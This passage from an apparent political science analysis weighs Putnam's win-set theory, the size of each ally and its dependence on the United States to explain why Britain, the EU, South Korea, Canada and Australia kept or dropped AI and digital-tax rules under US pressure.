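The case of the Emirates does not show that dependent democracies give way more often than autocracies in the same position, as we would expect if democracy were the weakness. Putnam's theory suggests that democratic institutions can help, because a leader who needs the consent of a parliament or a court has a smaller win-set, meaning fewer agreements that would be approved at home. European judges and the British campaigners for the digital tax made concessions harder, but the British AI bill had no such protection. Putnam does not limit this advantage to democracies, because an army or a ruling party can also block an agreement.

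Size does not explain much by itself. South Korea has a frontier AI law, though its population of about 52 million is smaller than Britain's. The EU's larger market helped it keep its duties for general-purpose models, but it also helped that those duties were already law. Canada gave up its tax even though that was law too. An ally facing an immediate threat probably needs both size and legal protection to keep its rules.

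Dependence on the United States best explains the record. It made allies vulnerable, but they mostly gave way when Washington objected to a specific rule and attached a penalty to it. South Korea and Australia each treated two rules differently, though neither country's dependence changed between its decisions. The failure to legislate on frontier AI therefore owes more to weak domestic support for the rules than the word "deference" implies.

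Future decisions could separate these explanations better than past ones. South Korea's deferral of fines could end in 2027. If Washington objected to the first fine on an American developer and Seoul then extended the deferral, that would be evidence of deference in AI regulation itself. If Congress made testing compulsory but Britain still passed no law, fear of Washington would seem a poor explanation for Britain's delay. Cabinet papers could settle the question of motive more directly. Britain normally opens them after 20 years, so those from early 2025 should become public in about 2045.
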